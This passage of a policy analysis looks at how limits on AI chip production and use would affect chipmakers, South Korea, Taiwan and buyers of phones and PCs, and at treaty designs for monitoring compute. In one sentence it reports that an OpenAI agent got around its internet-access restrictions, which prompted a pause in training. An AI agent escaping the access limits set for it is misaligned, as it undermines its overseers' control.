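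The Bank of Korea's figures also suggest that prices matter more than output. Nominal GDP, which includes price changes, was 21.9% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and chips supplied 70% of the increase, or about 15 percentage points, according to IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026). Real GDP, which leaves out price changes, should grow by only 3.9% this year. A fall in memory prices could therefore cut South Korean incomes much more than real growth.

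The Bank of Korea has estimated the effects of a chip downturn in which AI investment is delayed, financial markets weaken and Chinese makers supply more memory (홍, 2026, *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러*). Memory prices are 15% below the main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028. Growth is 3.4% instead of 4.1% in 2027, and 2.1% instead of 3.0% in 2028, which would leave output about 1.5% lower by the end of the second year. Exports stay above $1 trillion in 2027, then fall to around $900 billion. South Korea's economy would still grow, but memory makers would earn far less.

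The government has a large interest in those earnings. Shin Hyun-song, the central bank's governor, expects South Korean chipmakers' operating profits to approach 700 trillion won ($520 billion) in 2026, The Korea Times reports. That is more than a fifth of national income, or roughly $10,000 for each South Korean. He said the money would return to the wider economy through corporate taxes, dividends and investment. If companies paid, say, 20% of those profits in tax, the government would receive 140 trillion won, close to a fifth of its 2026 budget. But few households seem to have benefited so far, since private consumption fell 0.2% in the third quarter while the economy grew 1%.

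Taiwan's statistics agency was more explicit about the danger from AI policy. In November it named wider US controls on AI exports and possibly stricter AI regulation as risks to its forecast for 2027, according to Infobae's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PBI del 13,28% en 2026* (2026). It still expected strong demand, partly because large customers had signed multi-year supply agreements. Lu Cheng-tao, chief economist at President Capital Management, was less confident. He saw no serious problem in current orders but thought buying could well change in the first half of 2027, according to news.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent*.

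Taiwan's government also owns part of the company most at risk. Its National Development Fund has long held about 6.4% of TSMC. In October, The Standard (2026) reported TSMC's market value as $2.1 trillion, which makes the fund's holding worth about $134 billion. TSMC's shares had risen 64.5% since January. The wider Taiwanese market had risen by a similar amount, partly because TSMC makes up roughly two-fifths of the main index.

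### The United States, Japan and the Netherlands

AI investment adds less to American output than companies spend on it, because they import much of the hardware. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. A limit on AI chips would cut American investment, but Taiwanese and South Korean factories would lose many of the orders. The direct American losses would fall more on companies that design chips or run data centers, and on their shareholders.

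The United States is trying to bring more chip manufacturing home. TSMC had pledged $165 billion for Arizona by March 2025 and raised the total to $265 billion in July 2026. The federal government awarded the project up to $6.6 billion in grants, and a 35% tax credit on qualifying investment is probably worth much more. If TSMC built fewer fabs there, the government would save some of that money but lose jobs and domestic production it wants. TSMC's timetable depends on demand, so officials who want the fabs have a reason to want AI orders to continue.

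The federal government is also an investor, having taken a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. That month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the government received 25%. These arrangements give officials a financial reason to approve sales, but probably not a strong one. A 25% share of $10 billion in sales would be $2.5 billion, about 0.05% of yearly federal revenue.

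Japan sells chipmaking equipment and materials as well as chips. Its exports reached a record 11.8 trillion yen ($74.1 billion) in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Japan’s exports set record in October on strong chip-related demand* (2026), which also describes policymakers as wary of a slowdown in AI investment. The economy had shrunk in the third quarter because households were spending less, so a slowdown would come at a bad time. Japan has subsidized Rapidus, a domestic start-up that wants to make 2-nanometer chips, and TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto. Rapidus has to win customers from TSMC, which would be much harder if TSMC had spare capacity.

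The Netherlands depends on one company, ASML, which would lose sales if chipmakers cancelled new fabs. Even so, the Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports despite the lost sales. It has never let the company sell EUV machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licenses for some less advanced machines. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. Both governments acted under American pressure and for security reasons, so a country with a lot to lose may still agree to a limit if an important ally asks for it.

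### How chipmakers use their influence

Nvidia has openly opposed limits on where it can sell accelerators. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped AI chip exports to most countries. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association objected, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. The lobbying is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish because the new administration had its own reasons to drop a Biden policy.

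Nvidia had closer contact with the government over the H20, an accelerator it designed for China. In April 2025, the government began requiring a license to sell the chip there. In July, shortly after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses. The timing suggests that Huang's argument helped, though trade talks with China may also have contributed.

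If Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, it would have more reason to fight a limit on the total number of AI chips than an export ban. An export ban would mostly send its chips to other customers, who may pay just as much, while a total limit would reduce its sales everywhere. Its customers might not always take its side. A 2025 proposal called the GAIN AI Act would have made Nvidia and AMD offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported it, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

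Nvidia has also argued against controls built into the chips. In August 2025 it published a post opposing "kill switches" and backdoors, which it said would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. Chinese officials had just questioned the company about supposed backdoors in the H20, so it was speaking to customers in China as well as lawmakers in Washington. But the post is the clearest public evidence that Nvidia would resist some of the tools officials might use to enforce a limit.

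ASML gained influence with the Dutch government because it might expand elsewhere. In 2024, after the company complained about Dutch restrictions on foreign workers and students, the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and electricity around its headquarters. Countries that host large fabs may face similar pressure. A ministry that has promised roads, power and tax relief for a new fab will find it awkward to support a limit on AI chips that leaves it unused.

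South Korea has made larger promises. Its three "megaprojects", announced in June, call for at least $947 billion of investment in chips, data centers and AI that controls machines such as robots, according to Infobae's *Exportaciones surcoreanas logran 121.640 millones de dólares en noviembre debido a chips* (2026). In late November, the conglomerate GS began building a data center complex worth up to $90 billion as part of the plan. This gives South Korea a second reason to resist a limit, since it wants to use AI chips as well as supply their memory.

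The influence of shareholders is less certain. South Korea's National Pension Service held more than 7% of both Samsung and SK Hynix in 2025, and Samsung had about five million small shareholders. A limit that lowered chip prices could reduce the value of a South Korean's pension while making their next phone cheaper. Politicians have good reason to fear angry shareholders, but no pension fund seems to have campaigned against slower AI development, so shareholders' influence is only an inference.

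Dependence may also make limits harder to adopt the longer governments wait. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Barnett thinks each worsens the other, and that dependence would be harder to reverse. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt, so he has a reason to stress the risks of delay. But South Korea's export figures fit his concern. Limits adopted in 2025 would have put 28% of the country's exports at some risk, compared with 52% a year later.

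### Why the likely winners are quiet

Phone and PC makers would probably gain the most from cheaper memory, but no large one appears to have called for a limit on AI chips. Many of them also make money from the AI boom. Samsung sells both phones and memory, Dell and Lenovo sell both PCs and AI servers, and Foxconn assembles both iPhones and servers. A company that sells only cheap phones has a clearer interest in a limit, but far less influence in Washington, Seoul or Taipei.

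Consumers have an even harder time organizing. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Few people will spend time opposing a policy that costs each of them a little, but a small group with a lot at stake will organize. The buyer of a cheap phone might pay an extra $30 because of the memory shortage, while SK Hynix and Samsung stand to lose many billions of dollars if it ends. Even if the California lawsuit over DRAM prices succeeded, it wouldn't require anyone to build fewer AI data centers.

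People who live near data centers are much better organized, and they have votes in particular districts. They object to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. These campaigns could help phone and PC buyers without mentioning chips, because a canceled data center needs no accelerators, HBM or ordinary server memory. But a group that wants a project to move to another state can succeed without reducing total demand for chips.

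In South Korea and Taiwan, critics mainly complain about depending on one industry. AMRO, a regional body that monitors Asian economies, warns in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) that exports dominated by memory leave South Korea very sensitive to technology cycles. It recommends expanding into logic chips and other valuable products rather than selling less memory. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research sees a similar concentration in Taiwan, with AI suppliers getting most of the gains, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). Taiwan also relies increasingly on customers in the United States. 何 reports that the United States took 31.7% of Taiwan's exports in the first ten months of 2026, the highest share in 36 years, while the combined share of China and Hong Kong was the lowest in 27 years.

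These critics might support a gradual slowdown that gave other industries time to grow, but they would be much less likely to support a sudden one, which would cause the downturn they worry about.

### Would sold-out chipmakers lose from a slower pace?

A chipmaker that can't fill all its orders doesn't lose a sale when one customer cancels. It might even benefit if the slower pace prevented a later collapse in demand. Suppose a company can make 100 units a year, and demand over three years follows one of two paths.

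| | Boom and bust | Steady demand |
|---|---|---|
| Units wanted in year 1 | 130 | 105 |
| Units wanted in year 2 | 160 | 105 |
| Units wanted in year 3 | 60 | 105 |
| Units sold over three years | 260 | 300 |

At a constant price, the company earns 15% more from steady demand. But it can usually charge more during a shortage. If the price is 20% higher during the first two years of the boom, the company earns the same on either path (200 × 1.2 + 60 = 300). If the increase is larger, the company prefers the boom, unless the price then falls below normal in the third year.

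This puts TSMC and the memory makers in different positions. TSMC's prices have risen far less than DRAM prices, so it might well do better with steadier demand, and Wei's nervousness about overbuilding suggests he sees the risk. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earn extraordinary profits from the shortage and would lose them if it ended, even if they still sold every wafer.

The example assumes that the company doesn't expand, but TSMC is expanding. A limit that left its new fabs empty would cost TSMC far more than it would gain from a calmer market. TSMC would therefore be more likely to accept a slow, predictable rise in AI orders than a fixed cap. No chipmaker has publicly asked for either.

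Analysts disagree about whether slower AI research would reduce chip orders. Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X Management, says in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) that a slower pace would only spread development over a longer time and help companies earn money from what they had built. But Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson predicts in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) that if progress slows, cloud companies will "just all stop building data centers" and collect the profits from the ones they have. He compares this to Amazon, which built fewer warehouses after the pandemic and had more cash as a result.

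The disagreement is mainly about why cloud companies are buying chips. If they need them to serve present customers, they will keep buying while research slows down. If they are preparing for much more capable models, they could postpone a large part of their orders. Both reasons probably matter, so chipmakers would lose some growth but keep most of their sales if AI slowed. Chips used to run existing models would also be easier to defend politically than chips for training new ones.

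### What happened after the calls for pacing

In autumn 2026, investors had to consider a slowdown proposed by AI companies themselves. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, shared safety standards and more international cooperation. He wasn't asking for a halt to training, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown*. None of these steps limited chip sales. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him.

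Markets could first respond on Monday, September 14. The South Korean figures come from Asianet Newsable, and the American figures, which cover only the morning, come from Roytburg.

| Shares | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix | more than −5% |
| Samsung | −3.8% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% |
| Nvidia | more than −3% |
| Amazon | −1.6% |
| Meta | about +1.4% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% |
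| Alphabet | almost +2% |

Investors also had other reasons to sell that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. But this news would normally hurt cloud companies too, and three of the four largest rose. The four gained about 0.9% on average, nearly seven percentage points better than the chip index. The split fits Luria's argument that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI equipment while saving money for those that buy it.

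That gap is an imperfect measure of how much the call hurt chip shares. It also includes any gain investors expected for the cloud companies, and chip shares often move more sharply than others on bad economic news. Intel and AMD fell 5 to 6% that morning, more than Nvidia, which depends almost entirely on data centers. If the call had been the only cause, Nvidia would probably have fallen at least as far. Intel may have fallen further because it hopes to win the customers that TSMC can't serve, but investors' general mood could explain the difference just as well.

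A fall of that size wasn't unusual in 2026 either. In June, chip shares had their worst week since 2020 (Amir, 2026, *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020*). Semafor's *Chip stocks fall after extended rally* attributes another drop to doubts about whether the AI spending boom could last, and ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) describes a further slide in July. Burgess and colleagues report that by the weekend of Amodei's call, one measure of American chip shares was already 14% below its June level. The decline therefore began before the call, though the call probably caused part of Monday's fall.

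Luria doubted that the companies were really slowing down, because none had announced a moratorium on training. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in late September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. But a company that pauses training still has its chips and its orders for more, and it can use some of the chips it has to serve customers until training resumes.

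Chipmakers saw no sign of a fall in orders. *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) reports that, a few days after the call, industry sources expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising. By October TSMC had raised its revenue forecast again, and Nvidia had made larger purchase commitments. Zavier Wong had warned that chipmakers would quickly feel the effect if the biggest buyers paced their spending, whether because of funding costs or slower development of new models, The Straits Times reports. Those buyers hadn't done so by the autumn, so his prediction remained untested.

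Samsung's shares fell in October after the company forecast a rise of more than 780% in quarterly operating profit, which was less than investors had expected. Someone looking only at the dates could easily blame the fall on the calls for pacing.

Investors seem to have taken the November elections more seriously than Amodei's call. Micron's shares fell 17.5% in a day after the elections, compared with 3.9% in overnight trading after the call. The comparison is rough because the second figure covers only overnight trading, and other news could have added to either fall. Still, a larger reaction to the elections would make sense, because elected officials can stop a data center, while an AI company can go back on a promise to slow down.

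Neither the Taiwanese nor the South Korean government appears to have answered Amodei directly, but their official forecasters became more optimistic after his call. Between August and November, Taiwan's statistics agency raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 6.0% to 6.5%, and the Bank of Korea raised its own from 2.9% to 4.1%, its largest upward revision since it began making these forecasts in 2008. Shin pointed to chipmakers' orders and long-term contracts.

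The Bank of Korea also listed four things that could start a chip downturn: slow profits from AI services, trouble financing investment, a surge in memory supply, and prices too high for buyers of ordinary memory. It didn't list a deliberate slowdown by AI companies, 홍 reports. Taiwan's agency included regulation among its risks but still raised its forecast. Officials in both countries evidently expected the orders to continue, so their calm in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would respond to a limit that reduced orders.

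## Designing limits on AI compute that spare other computing

A government that wanted to slow AI could limit the factories, the parts, the finished chips, the data centers, or the work the chips do. Two limits that slowed AI by the same amount could affect phone and PC buyers very differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, asks which bottlenecks in the supply chain matter most, "ideally those specific to AI". HBM stacking and CoWoS packaging come closest to being specific to AI, since wafers, cleanrooms and lithography machines also serve other buyers.

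| Where the limit acts | Who would enforce it | Effect on general computing this year | Effect over a decade | Chipmakers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading-edge fab capacity | Governments that host fabs | Fewer wafers if AI buyers pay more | Lasting shortage | High prices, little growth |
| HBM and CoWoS output | South Korea, Taiwan and the United States | More DRAM and wafers | Later nodes may slip | Large loss |
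| Sales of fast accelerators | Trade officials | More DRAM and wafers, if total sales fall | Later nodes may slip, if total sales fall | Kept if other buyers step in |
| Large data centers | National and local governments | Most relief, including server memory | Later nodes may slip | Largest loss |
| Uses of installed chips | Inspectors and cloud companies | Little change | Smallest risk to nodes | Mostly kept |

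### Factories, parts and finished chips

A cap on all leading-edge wafers would be fairly easy to check but bad for other buyers. Suppose a foundry may make only 100 wafers, and AI companies take 60 of them. If AI companies later outbid other buyers for 80, everyone else's supply falls from 40 to 20. A cap on wafers that carry AI designs avoids this, but inspectors have to know which designs the fab is making. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections that would hold a fab to a maximum number of chips or to authorized designs. It also lists complete shutdowns, which governments could confirm with satellite images and electricity readings.

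A cap on HBM and CoWoS packaging would not restrict ordinary wafer production. Memory makers could use the freed wafers for ordinary DRAM, which yields three to four times as many bits per wafer as HBM. But the cap would have to cover substitutes, including Intel's EMIB packaging. AI chips are already the main source of demand for GDDR7 graphics memory, and AI servers use the same low-power DRAM as phones. If accelerator designers replaced scarce HBM with more of either, gamers and phone buyers would face higher prices. Some supercomputers and router chips also use the capped components and would need exemptions.

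Limits on accelerator sales usually depend on speed. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

A speed threshold can affect the wrong products. In 2023 US officials set a threshold for chips sold to China at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 5,285, so Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese gamers. Thresholds can also waste silicon. Nvidia's H20, made for China, used the H100's large die with much of its circuitry switched off. Its TPP was only 2,368, so a buyer needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100 by this measure. A limit on the total performance sold would give companies less reason to build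 such chips.

### The restriction on HBM sales to China

In December 2024 the United States began restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, including HBM that South Korean companies made with American technology. The rule identified HBM by how much data it moved per second for each square millimeter of area. Chinese phone makers could still buy ordinary DRAM from the same suppliers, which shows that officials can restrict HBM without restricting other memory.

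The restriction on China is much weaker evidence of what a worldwide cut would do. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung sent Chinese customers about $1.4 billion of HBM that December. The controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, but the four large US chip designers increased their HBM spending by around $20 billion in 2025 and took nearly all the supply in the second half of the year. Memory makers therefore had no reason to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM. A worldwide cap would leave no other group of AI companies to buy the HBM. It would free wafers for phones and PCs. Unlike the restriction on China, it would also reduce memory makers' income.

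### Data centers and permitted uses

Limiting the number of data centers would free the most memory, but current US policy targets who uses them. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that new rules in November restricted remote access to advanced US chips. According to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, a planned rule would require licenses for foreign data centers that can supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), roughly that of 750 H100s. Existing operators would have 90 days to get a license, and commercial recommendation systems would be exempt.

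Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reports that the rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says the government is now claiming a power to license computing that its lawyers had earlier said it lacked. He thinks the outcome depends on enforcement. Even with good enforcement, other customers could buy the chips, so memory might not get cheaper.

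A limit on uses would let companies keep their chips but ban some of what they do with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Companies would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations but could keep running existing models.

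The tools for checking how compute is used are at very different stages of development. Ansari (2026) rates 20 of them in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread.

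Scientists would face some of these checks too. Ansari points out that power readings alone aren't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. The draft treaty would let inspectors restrict numerical precision to separate AI from other work. But some scientists run simulations on low-precision AI circuits by emulating double precision, and such a restriction could slow their programs or make them look like AI.

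### Monitoring production and stopping it

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the production of its HBM and logic dies to its installation in a declared data center. Scher and colleagues expect this monitoring to have "relatively small spillover effects". Phone chips may come from the same production lines, but inspectors could recognize current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

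Monitoring AI chip production seems possible without burdening other computing much. HBM dies have vertical connections that laptop DRAM lacks, and a foundry knows whose design is on each wafer. If monitoring took 1,000 inspectors at $300,000 each per year, it would cost $300 million a year. The world produced roughly 3.8 million 3-to-5-nanometer wafers in 2025, so that would add about $80 per wafer, or 0.4% of a $20,000 price. Phone companies might worry more about inspectors seeing unreleased designs.

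Stopping production would have much larger effects. The draft would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track. A council led by the United States and China could also cap yearly output, while allowing replacements and modest expansion. Neither measure would stop a fab from making phone chips. But because AI products take nearly 60% of N3 wafers and HBM takes about a quarter of DRAM wafers, a large cut would give other buyers more capacity at first but remove income that helps pay for later nodes. The estimate of small spillovers doesn't cover these effects.

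The wording of a halt also affects how much other computing it spares. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes halting production at any fab that inspectors can't track, which could include the fab's phone chips. In the worst case, the proposal would halt production of new chips, though the paper describes this as unlikely because the industry is concentrated enough for inspectors to monitor.

Two other rules in Scher and colleagues' draft could do more harm to general computing than monitoring would. One restricts research that improves the manufacture of "AI-relevant chips or chip components". TSMC's work on its A14 node fits that description, although phones will use the node too. The coalition could classify the research as controlled, which would let it continue under supervision, or as prohibited. A ban would block the same improvements in phone chips, and TSMC couldn't use its savings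 to get around it.

The other rule, in the same article as the monitoring, would require authorization to sell chips made at 28 nanometers or below to countries outside the treaty, even if the chips were not for AI. This would cover nearly all current phone and PC processors. Sales between members would remain unrestricted, so the burden would depend heavily on how many countries joined.

Enforcement between rivals remains the main obstacle. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, and that Amodei, who had proposed one, conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

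### Keeping small computers out of scope

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a narrower system. Countries would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met agreed safeguards. A registry of these chips could start with reports from six companies. Belfield writes that small-scale and non-AI compute "should mostly be excluded". He cites an estimate that the top AI chips are less than 1% of all chips made on processes below 7 nanometers, so the rules could exempt nearly every device.

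That is a good argument about the burden of inspection, but a count of chips doesn't show how much silicon they use. Suppose a wafer yields either 20 accelerators or 500 phone processors. If accelerators take 12% of wafers, they make up about 0.5% of the chips. If they take 60%, they still make up less than 6%. A rule that covers very few chips could therefore affect most of a node's wafers.

Scher and colleagues set a much lower limit than the US rule on foreign data centers. Any group of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. But about 48 RTX 4090s have the same total processing performance, so it could also cover a visual effects studio or a university laboratory. The draft also names "every supercomputer".

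The draft's definitions need more work to spare ordinary offices. A Copilot+ laptop's neural accelerator performs at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 320. The draft treats chips in one place as a cluster, so on a literal reading, about 800 of these laptops in an office would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, and they leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex.

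The limit might also have to fall over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the limit fell by a factor of 3 each year to keep up, it would drop from 16 H100s to one RTX 4090 in about three and a half years. Governments might then end up monitoring home computers, which is a reason to restrict some AI research as well as chips.

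Barnett also recommends that governments keep chipmaking concentrated, since new chips are easier to track when they come from few factories. This conflicts with the interests of phone and PC buyers, who usually get lower prices when more chipmakers compete. Acer's chief executive is counting on Chinese memory makers to relieve the shortage, and controls on chipmaking equipment could prevent that relief. Governments could focus these controls on the machines that stack HBM, but the tools that make HBM wafers also make ordinary DRAM.

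### A cap at the 2026 level

Suppose governments hold yearly accelerator output at its 2026 level from the start of 2027, and purchases of the CPUs, switches and server memory used with accelerators also stay level. N3 output grows by a quarter, from 1.2 million wafers to 1.5 million. As in the earlier DRAM example, AI takes half of DRAM supply in 2026 and total supply grows by 18%. DRAM amounts are percentages of 2026 supply, so the total rises from 100 to 118.

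| | 2026 | 2027 without a cap | 2027 with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers for AI | 720,000 | 1,290,000 | 720,000 |
| N3 wafers left for others | 480,000 | 210,000 | 780,000 |
| DRAM for AI | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| DRAM left for others | 50 | 43 | 68 |
| TSMC's capital spending | $60–64 billion | $75 billion | about $53 billion |

The cap frees 570,000 N3 wafers for other buyers. Those buyers probably couldn't use them all, since phone makers get only 437,000 in total in Chiam and colleagues' plan for 2026, and many of those companies are moving to N2. TSMC would more likely leave some of the planned N3 capacity unbuilt.

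The memory gain is more useful, but it depends on how AI companies spend their money. In 2026, about half of AI's DRAM capacity goes to HBM and half to ordinary server memory. If the companies responded to the cap by doubling their server memory purchases from 25 to 50, AI would again take 75 and other buyers would get 43, the same as without a cap. HBM use could also rise if each accelerator carried more of it, so a cap meant to free memory would have to limit more than the number of chips.

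TSMC's capital spending would be about $22 billion below the average forecast for 2027, which would affect toolmakers and builders first. In the earlier roadmap model, a permanent cap of this kind doesn't delay the first two new nodes, but it delays the third by about five months and the fourth by 13. The memory gain would also shrink over the decade, because memory makers would build fewer fabs once prices fell.

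Such a cap would still let AI computing grow. If AI companies doubled their stock of chips in 2026, the stock at the end of that year would equal two years of output at the 2026 rate. If chips last five years, the stock would eventually grow to five years of output, 2.5 times its size at the end of 2026. Faster chips would increase computing power further. A cap on total computing power would prevent this growth but cost chipmakers more.

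### Reducing the cost to other computing

A gradual cap would give chipmakers time to finish fabs already under construction and cancel those not yet started. If output could rise by 50% in the first year and 25% in the second, then had to stay level, AI companies would get 75% more accelerators over three years than under an immediate freeze. They could also stockpile, as Chinese buyers did before the HBM restriction. Scher and colleagues warn that bringing data centers under monitoring in stages could give countries more chances to hide chips. Governments could reduce these risks by registering chips and limiting training from the first day, and phasing in only the production cap, but the extra chips would still exist if the agreement broke down.

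Public money could keep node development on schedule after AI orders fell. In the earlier case where AI spending nearly ends, TSMC would probably spend $45 billion a year, but staying on schedule costs $50 billion. Governments could cover the remaining $5 billion a year, which is less than the $6.6 billion in grants that the US government awarded the Arizona project. However, better transistors also make better accelerators, so the subsidy would undermine a cap on the number of chips. A cap on total computing power would mostly solve that problem. Governments could also favor A13, which suits phones and PCs, over A12, but both use the A14 transistor, so AI chips would still get some of the benefit. Governments would also have to allow the research that Scher and colleagues' draft might prohibit.

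Purchase guarantees would deal with the risk of empty fabs. A government could promise to pay for up to 200,000 unsold wafers of phone, PC or server chips a year. At $20,000 each, that would cost at most $4 billion, and nothing if customers bought every wafer. But the same fabs could return to making AI chips if a country left the agreement. Scher and colleagues would allow caps on AI chip output partly to prevent such excess capacity. A quick return would be harder if the guarantees covered only wafers for other products and the HBM stacking and CoWoS lines closed. For memory, governments should guarantee a volume rather than a price, since a high guaranteed price would keep phones and PCs expensive.

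Compensating chip owners would not serve the same purpose. Scher and colleagues note that the US government must pay for private property it seizes for public use. That requirement could protect a company whose accelerators were seized, but TSMC and SK Hynix would mainly lose future orders and would probably get no compensation for them.

Limiting use instead of production would protect chipmakers' revenue best, if companies still wanted chips to run existing models. It would also leave a large stock of accelerators that a government could turn back to training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain. They still prefer to keep the chips under inspection, because people could go on using current AI. Slower network connections between chips could help prevent a return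 to training, which needs far more data to pass between chips than running a finished model does. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

Phone and PC buyers would get the least immediate help from this approach. AI companies could keep buying HBM and server memory, so the DRAM shortage could continue even if the limit on training worked.
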